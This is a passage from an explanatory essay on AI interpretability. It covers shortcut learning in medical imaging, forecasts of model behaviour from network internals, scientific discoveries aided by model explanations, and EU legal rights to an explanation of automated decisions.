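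| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Score at the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at the original hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. When the diagnosis was equally common at the original hospitals, the model's scores there and in Indiana barely differed.

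Developers built many more models with this fault during the COVID-19 pandemic. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. Developers had often taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their healthy or other images from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

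DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to find out why. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, and the edges of the picture. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also the markers and borders. As a check, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This shifted both predictions in the expected direction, by far more than swapping random patches of the same size usually did.

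The explanations also cast doubt on the performance that remained. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both the original and the outside data, so this shortcut could raise the outside score too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that outside tests alone are insufficient and that hospitals should not use such models without explainable AI. Their results support the first claim well but the second less so, because they looked for shortcuts after the models had failed, and maps that highlighted only the lungs would not have ruled shortcuts out. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, by Bassi and Attux, reports heatmaps that matched the areas radiologists consider important, yet the experiments still pointed to a bias in the data.

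Some shortcuts have no specific location in an image, so a map cannot highlight them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. The researchers found this by training networks that each detect one kind of difference, without having to explain a diagnostic model.

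### Forecasts from inside the network

More recent studies come closer to a fair test because they derive a forecast from a network's internals and check it on new data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could learn either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, reading from the left. Every training string satisfied both rules, like (()), or broke both, like )). All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on similar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ))((, which only the counting rule accepts.

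For their forecast, the researchers used only ordinary strings and looked for attention heads that gave distinctly more or less weight to brackets at points where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Merely counting brackets does not obviously require tracking this, so they expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on the new strings. But the forecast missed 32 per cent of the networks that followed the rule, because they had no such head.

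Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with two others. One used a few general statistics about attention, and the other used only the network's training settings, such as the number of layers. The scores measure how well each method ranked unseen networks by whether they followed the nesting rule.

| Basis of the forecast | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
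| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already tested networks with the same settings could therefore make the best forecasts without examining a network's internals. Examining them helped when the settings were new, which is also when forecasts are most needed.

The forecast didn't depend on a correct account of how the networks worked. When the researchers disabled attention patterns, networks with one type of nesting head followed the rule less, as expected, but networks with the other type followed it more. Heads of the second type were a sign that a network followed the rule, even though they apparently interfered with it. Eighteen single-layer networks judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, although no network did so on ordinary strings. A search for nesting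 heads would not have predicted this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on knowing the candidate rules and having hundreds of networks to compare. On a second task, in which 79 networks turned English statements into questions, a similar attention head gave a score of 0.76.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, forecast whether individual answers from the language model Llama 3 8B would be correct. One task was to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and the researchers located the activations that carry these intermediate results. They took these activations from each new question, copied them into the model while it processed other questions, and checked whether its output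 changed accordingly. If it reliably did, they forecast that its answer to the new question was correct.

When researchers changed the currency format, this method scored 0.856 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.631. Across ten such changes in five tasks, it was the best method in eight. Its advantage was smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism, as on general exam questions with distracting text added, where it scored 0.810 against 0.770 for confidence. The method is therefore promising for well-understood tasks, but these are a minority of what people ask language models to do.

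*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version of the problem as a competition. Entrants are given an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In trials on one model, a simple classifier using the model's internal representations was right 58 per cent of the time, and one using the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The uncertainty is large enough that the two classifiers may not differ in accuracy.

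Confidence also did better than saliency maps in a much larger test on chest X-rays. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions by each, across NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the networks reported were false alarms. If saliency maps reveal such errors, the maps for false alarms should be less concentrated on the chest. The researchers measured this by dividing the share of the highlighting inside the chest by the share of the image the chest took up.

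At NIH, this measure scored 0.484 for the first network, a convolutional one, so it was no better than guessing at telling true findings from false ones. The margin by which the network's output exceeded its threshold scored 0.646. In Hanoi the map measure rose to 0.618, but the margin still did better, at 0.685. A detector that combined the map measure with confidence never meaningfully improved on confidence alone. In Hanoi it did worse, because the relationship between map concentration and correctness had reversed. At NIH, findings with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given confidence, whereas in Hanoi they were more likely to be correct.

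A radiologist might notice more in a map than a single number captures. But on images that radiologists had also marked, the first network's maps peaked inside the abnormality in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 88.8 per cent for the radiologists' own marks.

The study also shows that a model can generalise in one respect and fail in another. In Hanoi, both networks ranked patients better than they had at NIH, probably because the labels there were more accurate. At Stanford, the first network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs fairly well, but the threshold chosen at NIH no longer suited its scores, so the network detected only 0.8 per cent of those patients, compared with 42.4 per cent at NIH. Testing the network on a small set of local cases with known diagnoses would quickly reveal this problem, which a heatmap of the image regions it relies on does not show.

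### Training models to use the right features

If a model generalises badly because it uses the wrong features, making it use better ones should improve its performance on outside data. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with their original newsgroup classifier. Ten online workers looked at LIME explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words, separately for each worker, and showed the new versions to further workers for two more rounds. With the varied selection of posts, the workers removed about 200 words on average, and each classifier took under 11 minutes of work. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know the web pages existed. The study had no comparison group that picked unsuitable words from a plain vocabulary list, so it's unclear how much the explanations contributed.

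Later methods build the correction into training. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains an image classifier together with a component that learns which regions matter for the task, and pushes the classifier's saliency towards those regions. When trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another, the classifier reached 96.63 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.92 per cent for the best other method. It was also more accurate than the other methods in most other pairings of collections. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives the model reasons along with the labels. On all three datasets, models trained this way on data with strong shortcuts did better on clean test data than models trained without reasons.

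These gains don't show that the corrected saliency caused the improvement. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained models with masks that marked the regions an expert considered important. This improved performance on shifted data, but how closely a model's saliency matched the expert's regions was not strongly related to how well it generalised. Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation may not always be caused by something at a particular location in the image, which fits the later findings about sharpness and contrast. Also, a developer who trains a model to produce sensible maps can't treat those maps as independent evidence that the model is sound.

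### Whether it is easier to refute a claim than to establish one

Perhaps explanations can show that a model won't generalise but not that it will. Relying on one bad feature may be enough to make a model fail elsewhere, but an explanation can only show that the model will work there if it has missed nothing important.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that supports the second half of this argument. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine Spanish word could represent "doctor" or "male", and both interpretations fit every training example. They predict different behaviour for female doctors and for men with other jobs, so only sentences about such people could show which is correct. An explanation based on data from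 the original source can therefore miss the same problems as a test set from that source. The paper also cites a case in which a feature linked to refusing requests, found with chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

An explanation can't always refute a claim reliably, because it can make a sound model look faulty, as the maps of hospital tags did in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Chapagai and colleagues found something similar with their second network, a vision transformer. Depending on the hospital, 21 to 51 per cent of its maps for reported findings were less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would have been. But the network's score rose from 0.817 at NIH to 0.886 in Hanoi, so the maps were probably a poor guide to what it used.

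Even a faithful explanation refutes the claim that a model will generalise only if the feature it identifies will behave differently in the new setting. The positioning shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found was present in both of their datasets. The tag in the horse photographs is a stronger case, because the editing experiments showed that the classifier depended on it and there is no reason to expect such tags on horse pictures elsewhere. In the pneumonia case, the judgement that the asthma pattern would not hold depended on doctors' knowledge of hospital care, which the graph did not show.

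The bracket networks reverse the asymmetry. Having a nesting head was strong evidence that a network would follow the nesting rule on new strings, while lacking one was weaker evidence that it would not. Li and colleagues could confidently predict that a network with a nesting head would follow the rule because they had already tested many similar networks on such strings. Proofs of accuracy also support a positive claim, but only for a stated distribution of inputs. A hospital that buys a single model has neither such a proof nor a set of similar models to test. It usually has past X-rays with known diagnoses, and running the model on those is a better guide than the model's saliency maps.

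## Case reports: what people have learned from explained models

Most of the evidence that explained models can give people new information comes from case reports, in which researchers describe what they learned from a model and how they checked it. By contrast, a hospital that runs a bought model on its own past X-rays learns how well the model works there, but nothing new about pneumonia.

### Learning about a case and learning about the world

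New information can be about an individual case. When the adviser in Lipton's example names a conference without saying why, the student can only accept or reject the advice. If the adviser added that the conference welcomes unfinished work, the student could weigh that against what she knows about her paper. *Goals of Interpretability* gives the example of a phone company whose model predicts which customers will cancel their contracts. The marketing team can hardly design a response without knowing why a customer is likely to leave.

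New information can also be a fact about the world that nobody knew. The predictions themselves may be useless when researchers are looking for such facts. Lipton notes that researchers sometimes train a model to predict something only as a way to explore the data.

Whether information is new also depends on who is learning it. *Goals of Interpretability* describes its author's entry in a competition to predict water supply. His model's importance scores showed that it relied most on snow in the surrounding mountains, so he tried other sources of snow data, and his predictions improved. The information was useful to him, but it would probably not have surprised a hydrologist.

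The experiments with supervisors mostly tested learning about the case at hand. The gains were small, but participants seldom got the feedback they needed to learn. The case reports below describe attempts to learn about the world.

### A theorem about knots

The clearest success is in pure mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict one property of a mathematical object from its other properties. If a network predicts better than chance, the properties may be related, and feature attribution can suggest which ones matter.

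They illustrate the idea with solids that have flat faces. Suppose a model receives a solid's number of corners, number of edges, volume and surface area, and has to predict the number of faces. Euler's formula gives the answer:

faces = edges − corners + 2

Euler's formula for polyhedra says that the number of faces equals the number of edges minus the number of corners, plus 2. A cube has 12 edges and 8 corners, so it has 6 faces. A model that had learned this formula would respond to changes in the number of edges and corners but not to changes in volume or area. A mathematician could use this to decide which quantities to include in a formula.

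The real problem concerned knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent or stretched. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, a whole number written σ. Others come from geometry, such as volume. For a large class called hyperbolic knots, the space around the knot has a natural curved geometry with a definite volume. Davies and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

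Their network could predict the signature from a long list of geometric invariants. They then calculated how sensitive its output was to each input, using the plain gradient method that passed the sanity checks on saliency maps. The three inputs that stood out all describe a doughnut-shaped surface that surrounds the knot like a tube. If this surface is cut open and laid flat, it becomes a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around the tube. The two sides account for three inputs because μ is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. A second network that received only these three inputs was almost as accurate as the first.

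The network did not supply a formula. The mathematicians plotted the signature against the real part of μ, saw a curved pattern, and worked out that a new quantity would straighten it. They called it the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

"Re" means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles, and it turned out to be close to twice the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give two examples:

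| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

The researchers first conjectured that the gap between the two quantities could not exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂

This conjecture was false, although several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported it. The researchers disproved it by taking three strands of a knot and twisting them together. If all three run in the same direction, each full twist changes the slope by about 9 and changes twice the signature by about 8. After a hundred twists, the two quantities are about 100 further apart, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

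They repaired the conjecture with another invariant that the attribution had ranked highly, the injectivity radius, which is roughly the size of the tightest spot in the space around the knot. They then proved that for some constant *c*, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would hold even if the attribution had misrepresented what the network did. For the same reason, the theorem is not evidence that the attribution was faithful. The attribution helped by narrowing a long list of invariants to three, after which the researchers could see the pattern in an ordinary plot. Davies and colleagues remark that mathematicians had overlooked the connection despite studying the field extensively.

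In their other case, the explanation revealed a less obvious pattern. The case involved certain polynomials, each belonging to a pair of permutations. Each of these pairs also has a graph, a network of points joined by edges. A conjecture about 40 years old holds that the polynomial can be calculated from the graph, even without labels on the edges. These graphs are too large for people to develop much intuition about. A neural network learned to predict the polynomials from the graphs fairly accurately, and the researchers examined the parts of each graph that mattered most to its predictions. One type of edge was more common in those parts than in the graphs as a whole, although the neural network never received the edge labels. The pattern persisted when they retrained the network ten times.

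When they asked why, they found a way to split every such graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved a formula for calculating the polynomial from those pieces. That splitting still depends on the labels. To settle the old conjecture, they would have to prove that the formula works for every splitting of the same kind. It worked in all of the roughly three million graphs they checked up to a certain size, and in more than 130,000 larger ones, but the false start with knots showed that agreement with the data can't replace a proof.

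### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

A chess program that plays better than any person can be a source of new information. Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play, and kept the ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from example positions and that were uncommon in human games.

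Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these ideas. They next studied AlphaZero's choices in some positions and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

The explanation consisted of well-chosen examples, without any description of the ideas in words. The study had only four players and compared each with his own earlier score, so practice could account for part of the improvement. A stricter test would give other grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's moves chosen at random, to see whether searching the activations added anything. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than results in games. Agreement is a reasonable measure for a program of AlphaZero's strength, but it would be a poor one in medicine, where a model that outperforms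 doctors overall can still be wrong about a particular disease.

### A new class of antibiotics

Wong and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on data about 39,312 compounds, including whether each had antibiotic activity and whether it was toxic to human cells. According to the review *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, they then used the networks to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

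The researchers wanted to find whole classes of antibiotic, not just rank individual molecules. For each promising molecule, they searched for a smaller part that would still lead the networks to predict antibiotic activity. Molecules that share such a part form a candidate class, which chemists can compare with known antibiotics and modify. New classes matter because few of the antibiotics introduced in the past 40 years belonged to one, according to another review, *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* (2024).

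Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. The active compounds were concentrated in the classes that the researchers had identified from the explanations. One class worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

This is a better test of explanations than a single lucky find, because the researchers could see whether the parts they had identified went together with activity across many compounds. But the parts show only what the networks associated with killing bacteria, and researchers need separate experiments to find out how the compounds kill them. Success in mice is also an early stage. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, write that around 90 per cent of candidate drugs fail before or during the first phase of human trials.

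Researchers have also found antibiotics using predictions alone. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* describes a team that tested 7,500 molecules against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a drug-resistant bacterium found in hospitals, and trained a network on the results. The network's predictions led them to abaucin, which is active against the bacterium. Explanations are therefore not necessary for finding a drug, but are more useful for working out what a group of successful molecules has in common.

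### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

The evidence is much weaker for a biological marker reported in January 2026. The biotechnology company Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a network with seven billion adjustable numbers, to analyse DNA. One use is to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The news outlet GEN described Pleiades as analysing changes in methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA. Earlier research had linked methylation to Alzheimer's.

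*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for what drove the predictions. Its researchers first trained simple probes and found that the network's activations contained accurate information about the methylation and length of each fragment. Because a network can hold information without using it, they then trained a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each entry in its dictionary contributed to the diagnosis. Nine entries accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

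To test the idea, the researchers built a much simpler model that used only fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They repeatedly resampled their 81 training participants, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and kept the 11 features that were useful in at least 90 per cent of the samples. They also built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, then tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study.

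| Information used | Score (0.5 is guesswork) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the markers reported earlier. Fragment length scored higher, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could change in a larger group. The evidence that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's at all is somewhat stronger, since its interval lies above 0.5.

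The simple model scored 0.51, about chance, on a set of Parkinson's patients. Goodfire suggests that the marker may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's, which would help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But the model may also have scored at chance because it doesn't generalise to the new dataset. To find out which, researchers would need to test it on people with Alzheimer's and people with Parkinson's whose samples were collected and processed in the same way.

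Even a large, successful test would not show why fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire acknowledges an "interpretability-to-biology gap", meaning that fragment length might reflect the disease itself or another difference between patients and healthy participants. The researchers matched the two groups in the training data by age and sex, which rules out the most obvious alternatives but not others, such as differences in how clinics handled the blood.

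### From the model to the world

The main objection to using explanations for discovery is that an explanation describes a model, and a conclusion about the world needs further assumptions. The explanation has to be faithful to the model, the pattern has to hold beyond the data, and the feature has to matter in itself instead of standing in for something nobody recorded. The asthma graph in the pneumonia model was faithful, but anyone who concluded from it that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have been wrong. Lipton points out that an unobserved cause could always be responsible for an association that a model has learned.

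Philosophers disagree about how much a model's opacity limits what people can understand from it. Boge discusses Emily Sullivan's argument that the limit comes from "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than from opacity. Räz and Beisbart reply that without an explanation, people gain at most some general grasp of a subject and cannot say why something happens. Boge largely agrees with them and describes two ways explanations can help. Scientists can find out how the model arrives at its predictions and adopt the method themselves, or find out which variables it relies on and use them to build a separate theory that people can understand.

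The knot theorem is a good example of Boge's latter route, with the natural slope as the theory. He cites similar work in physics, where researchers have turned what a network learned into readable formulas, but notes that they used well-understood benchmark data and that unfamiliar data could be much harder. The cases also support Sullivan in one respect. A proof settled the knot result and laboratory tests settled the antibiotic result, and a more detailed account of either network would not have replaced the proof or the tests.

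A common reply to the objection is that a hypothesis only has to be testable, and its source doesn't have to prove it. Lipton thinks it reasonable to hope that people could interpret models to generate hypotheses, which scientists could then test by experiment. Goodfire similarly calls its work "hypothesis triage", a way to decide which ideas to investigate first. On this view, a wrong suggestion does little harm and may even help. For example, the failed conjecture about knots was wrong in a way that showed the mathematicians what was missing.

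The reply is convincing where tests are quick and decisive. Davies and colleagues could check a conjecture on large datasets of knots and then try to prove it. Establishing why fragment length predicts Alzheimer's would take years of laboratory and clinical work, and every false lead would take money away from better ones. In cases like this, explanations need to produce good hypotheses more often than easier methods do, such as asking experts or looking for simple correlations in the data. Goodfire compared its marker with earlier ones, but only on those 25 people.

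### Why there is no success rate

Nobody knows how often explained models lead to discoveries, because nobody knows how many attempts have failed. Researchers write up the projects that worked, and journals have little reason to publish a study of a network whose most important features turned out to mean nothing.

Researchers can calculate a success rate in experiments with planted faults, but they have no list of undiscovered scientific facts to count against. They could still estimate a rate by registering each project before looking at the explanations, recording every hypothesis that follows, and reporting what happened to each one. They could also give experts a list of hypotheses, some from explanations and some from simpler analyses, without saying which are which, and compare how many of each kind survive testing.

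The published cases suggest where to expect success. Davies and colleagues say their method needs large datasets, patterns that show up in examples small enough to calculate, and a relationship that a network can learn. Experts also did much of the work in every case. The knot theorists could see from the attribution which three numbers to look at, but someone still had to think of dividing one by another.

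### Correct answers that people had to work to understand

In 2026, mathematics provided examples of the reverse situation, in which an AI system produced a correct result and understanding came later. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if such a map passes a standard test for never giving two nearby inputs the same output, then no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, found with the AI system Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof checker the same day in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. A person can also check it with a short calculation, but the mathematician Terence Tao wrote the next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*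 (2026) on his blog What's new, that the formula looks like "a massive miracle", because well over a thousand terms would normally have to cancel. Mathematicians soon explained much of it. The map is closely related to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can be split this way in three ways, depending on which factor is separated from the other two, so three different inputs give the same output. A small change to the input can't turn one of these splittings into another, which is why nearby inputs never give the same output. Tao still had no satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, which he could verify only by calculation. These explanations also don't show how Claude Fable found the counterexample.

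In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a statement against AI companies' race to solve famous problems. They argued that the aims of mathematics also include "conceptual understanding and insight", and that the mass production of AI proofs endangers the human culture that provides this understanding (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). Two mathematicians replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and thinks that machine-made proofs, once formally verified, give them more to build on. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but notes that universities and journals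 have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish.

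## How explanations are used in practice and what the law requires

Explainable AI has produced thousands of papers, but surveys suggest that few of them test an explanation on its intended readers. Organisations have mostly used explanations to help their own engineers. Someone refused a loan because of a model's prediction depends on the law for an explanation, and the law gives the goal of justified predictions its most concrete form.

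### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian for three months to refine a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. After excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, they found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" beside "AI" or "machine learning". Only 253 of these also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview" in the title or abstract.

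Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported some kind of study with people. Those 128 are 0.7 per cent of the 18,254 papers, so Suh and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of papers in the field offer evidence from people.

The conclusion is too strong, because 0.7 per cent is a lower bound. The search terms don't include "user study" or "participants", which are two of the most common ways to describe such an experiment. An abstract may also leave the experiment out, and nobody scored the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues answer that even if their search missed nine studies out of ten, the true figure would be only 7 per cent. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues (2023) of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users. Nauta and colleagues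 chose papers that introduced a new method of explanation, whereas the Scopus search also picked up papers that merely apply an existing one. The share for the whole field probably lies between the two figures.

A low share would not be a fault in every kind of research. Volunteers can't strengthen a proof that a small network is accurate by reading it, and the theorem about knots needed checking by mathematicians, not a user study. Researchers can also test whether an attention head predicts a network's behaviour on new data without recruiting anyone. But only an experiment with people can support a claim that an explanation will help a doctor or a loan officer judge a prediction.

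In the same survey, 109 of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases like "human evaluation" or "user feedback" did not test the explanation with people. Some considered it enough to describe the model as explainable by design. Others only compared the model's output with labels that people had written.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Suh and colleagues found that many papers asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. The beer-review experiment showed that people can find explanations useful even when the explanations don't improve their decisions.

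Nauta and colleagues found that one paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples of explanations that look sensible. The edge detector in the sanity checks shows why this is inadequate, since it produced sensible-looking pictures without using a model. Nauta and colleagues propose judging explanations on twelve properties, including correctness (roughly what this field calls faithfulness) and compactness. Researchers can measure several of these without the expense of a user study.

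### Who uses explanations inside organisations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. They found that most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug their models, and that few reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

There are good reasons for this pattern. An engineer who sees an odd attribution score can look at the data, change the model and run it again, so she loses only an afternoon if the explanation is misleading. A customer receives one explanation and has no model to test it on. Companies also have reasons to keep explanations from outsiders, since an explanation might reveal a trade secret or help applicants game their scores, as in Lipton's credit-limit example.

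The interviews predate today's chatbots, but engineers and researchers, including those at Anthropic, are still the first users of many explanations. They use them to correct the model, which mainly serves the aim of aligned goals and does not directly help a customer who wants to know why a bank turned her down. Companies usually explain such decisions to customers only when they are obliged to.

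### The Austrian phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human review the case. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, and lawyers long disagreed about whether such a right existed.

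The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, that her finances were not sound enough.

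CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her any more. It had already given her a score and stated that it had weighted certain data about her equally. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information was not enough. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

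When CK challenged the refusal, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. His list included her personal data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The court saw clear signs that what the agency had told her was untrue. The agency had said her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had received an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

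The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much the GDPR required. The judges held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Their main reason was that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. CK must therefore be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used. She must also be able to understand how it used them, according to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency cannot avoid this by pointing out that its calculations are complex.

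The judges did not adopt the expert's list. In their view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but left that decision to the Vienna court. Their suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier.

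Under this standard, an explanation has to be intelligible, so the agency cannot simply hand over the formula. It also has to describe what the agency "actually applied", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A bank would fail the test if it had a language model write its refusal letters and they gave clear, plausible reasons that had played no part in the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union also said that if the real assessment of CK differed from the one the agency had reported to her, the agency would have to explain how it reached the real one.

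However, CK has limited means of checking whether an explanation is true. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped, but it contains their personal data and perhaps trade secrets. The judges ruled that the agency must give any such material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake conflicts with the GDPR, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

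A lender cannot easily avoid these duties by having an outside agency calculate the score and a clerk sign off on the decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR right may not apply, however, if the clerk seriously reconsiders each case.

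### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission, lets a person demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be fully automated, so the right still applies if a clerk is involved. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

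The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This wording focuses less on how the model works internally than the GDPR ruling does. A bank might be able to comply by saying that a loan officer treated the score as one consideration among several and refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's debts, without explaining why the score was low. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so an applicant would normally rely on the GDPR to challenge a fully automated refusal.

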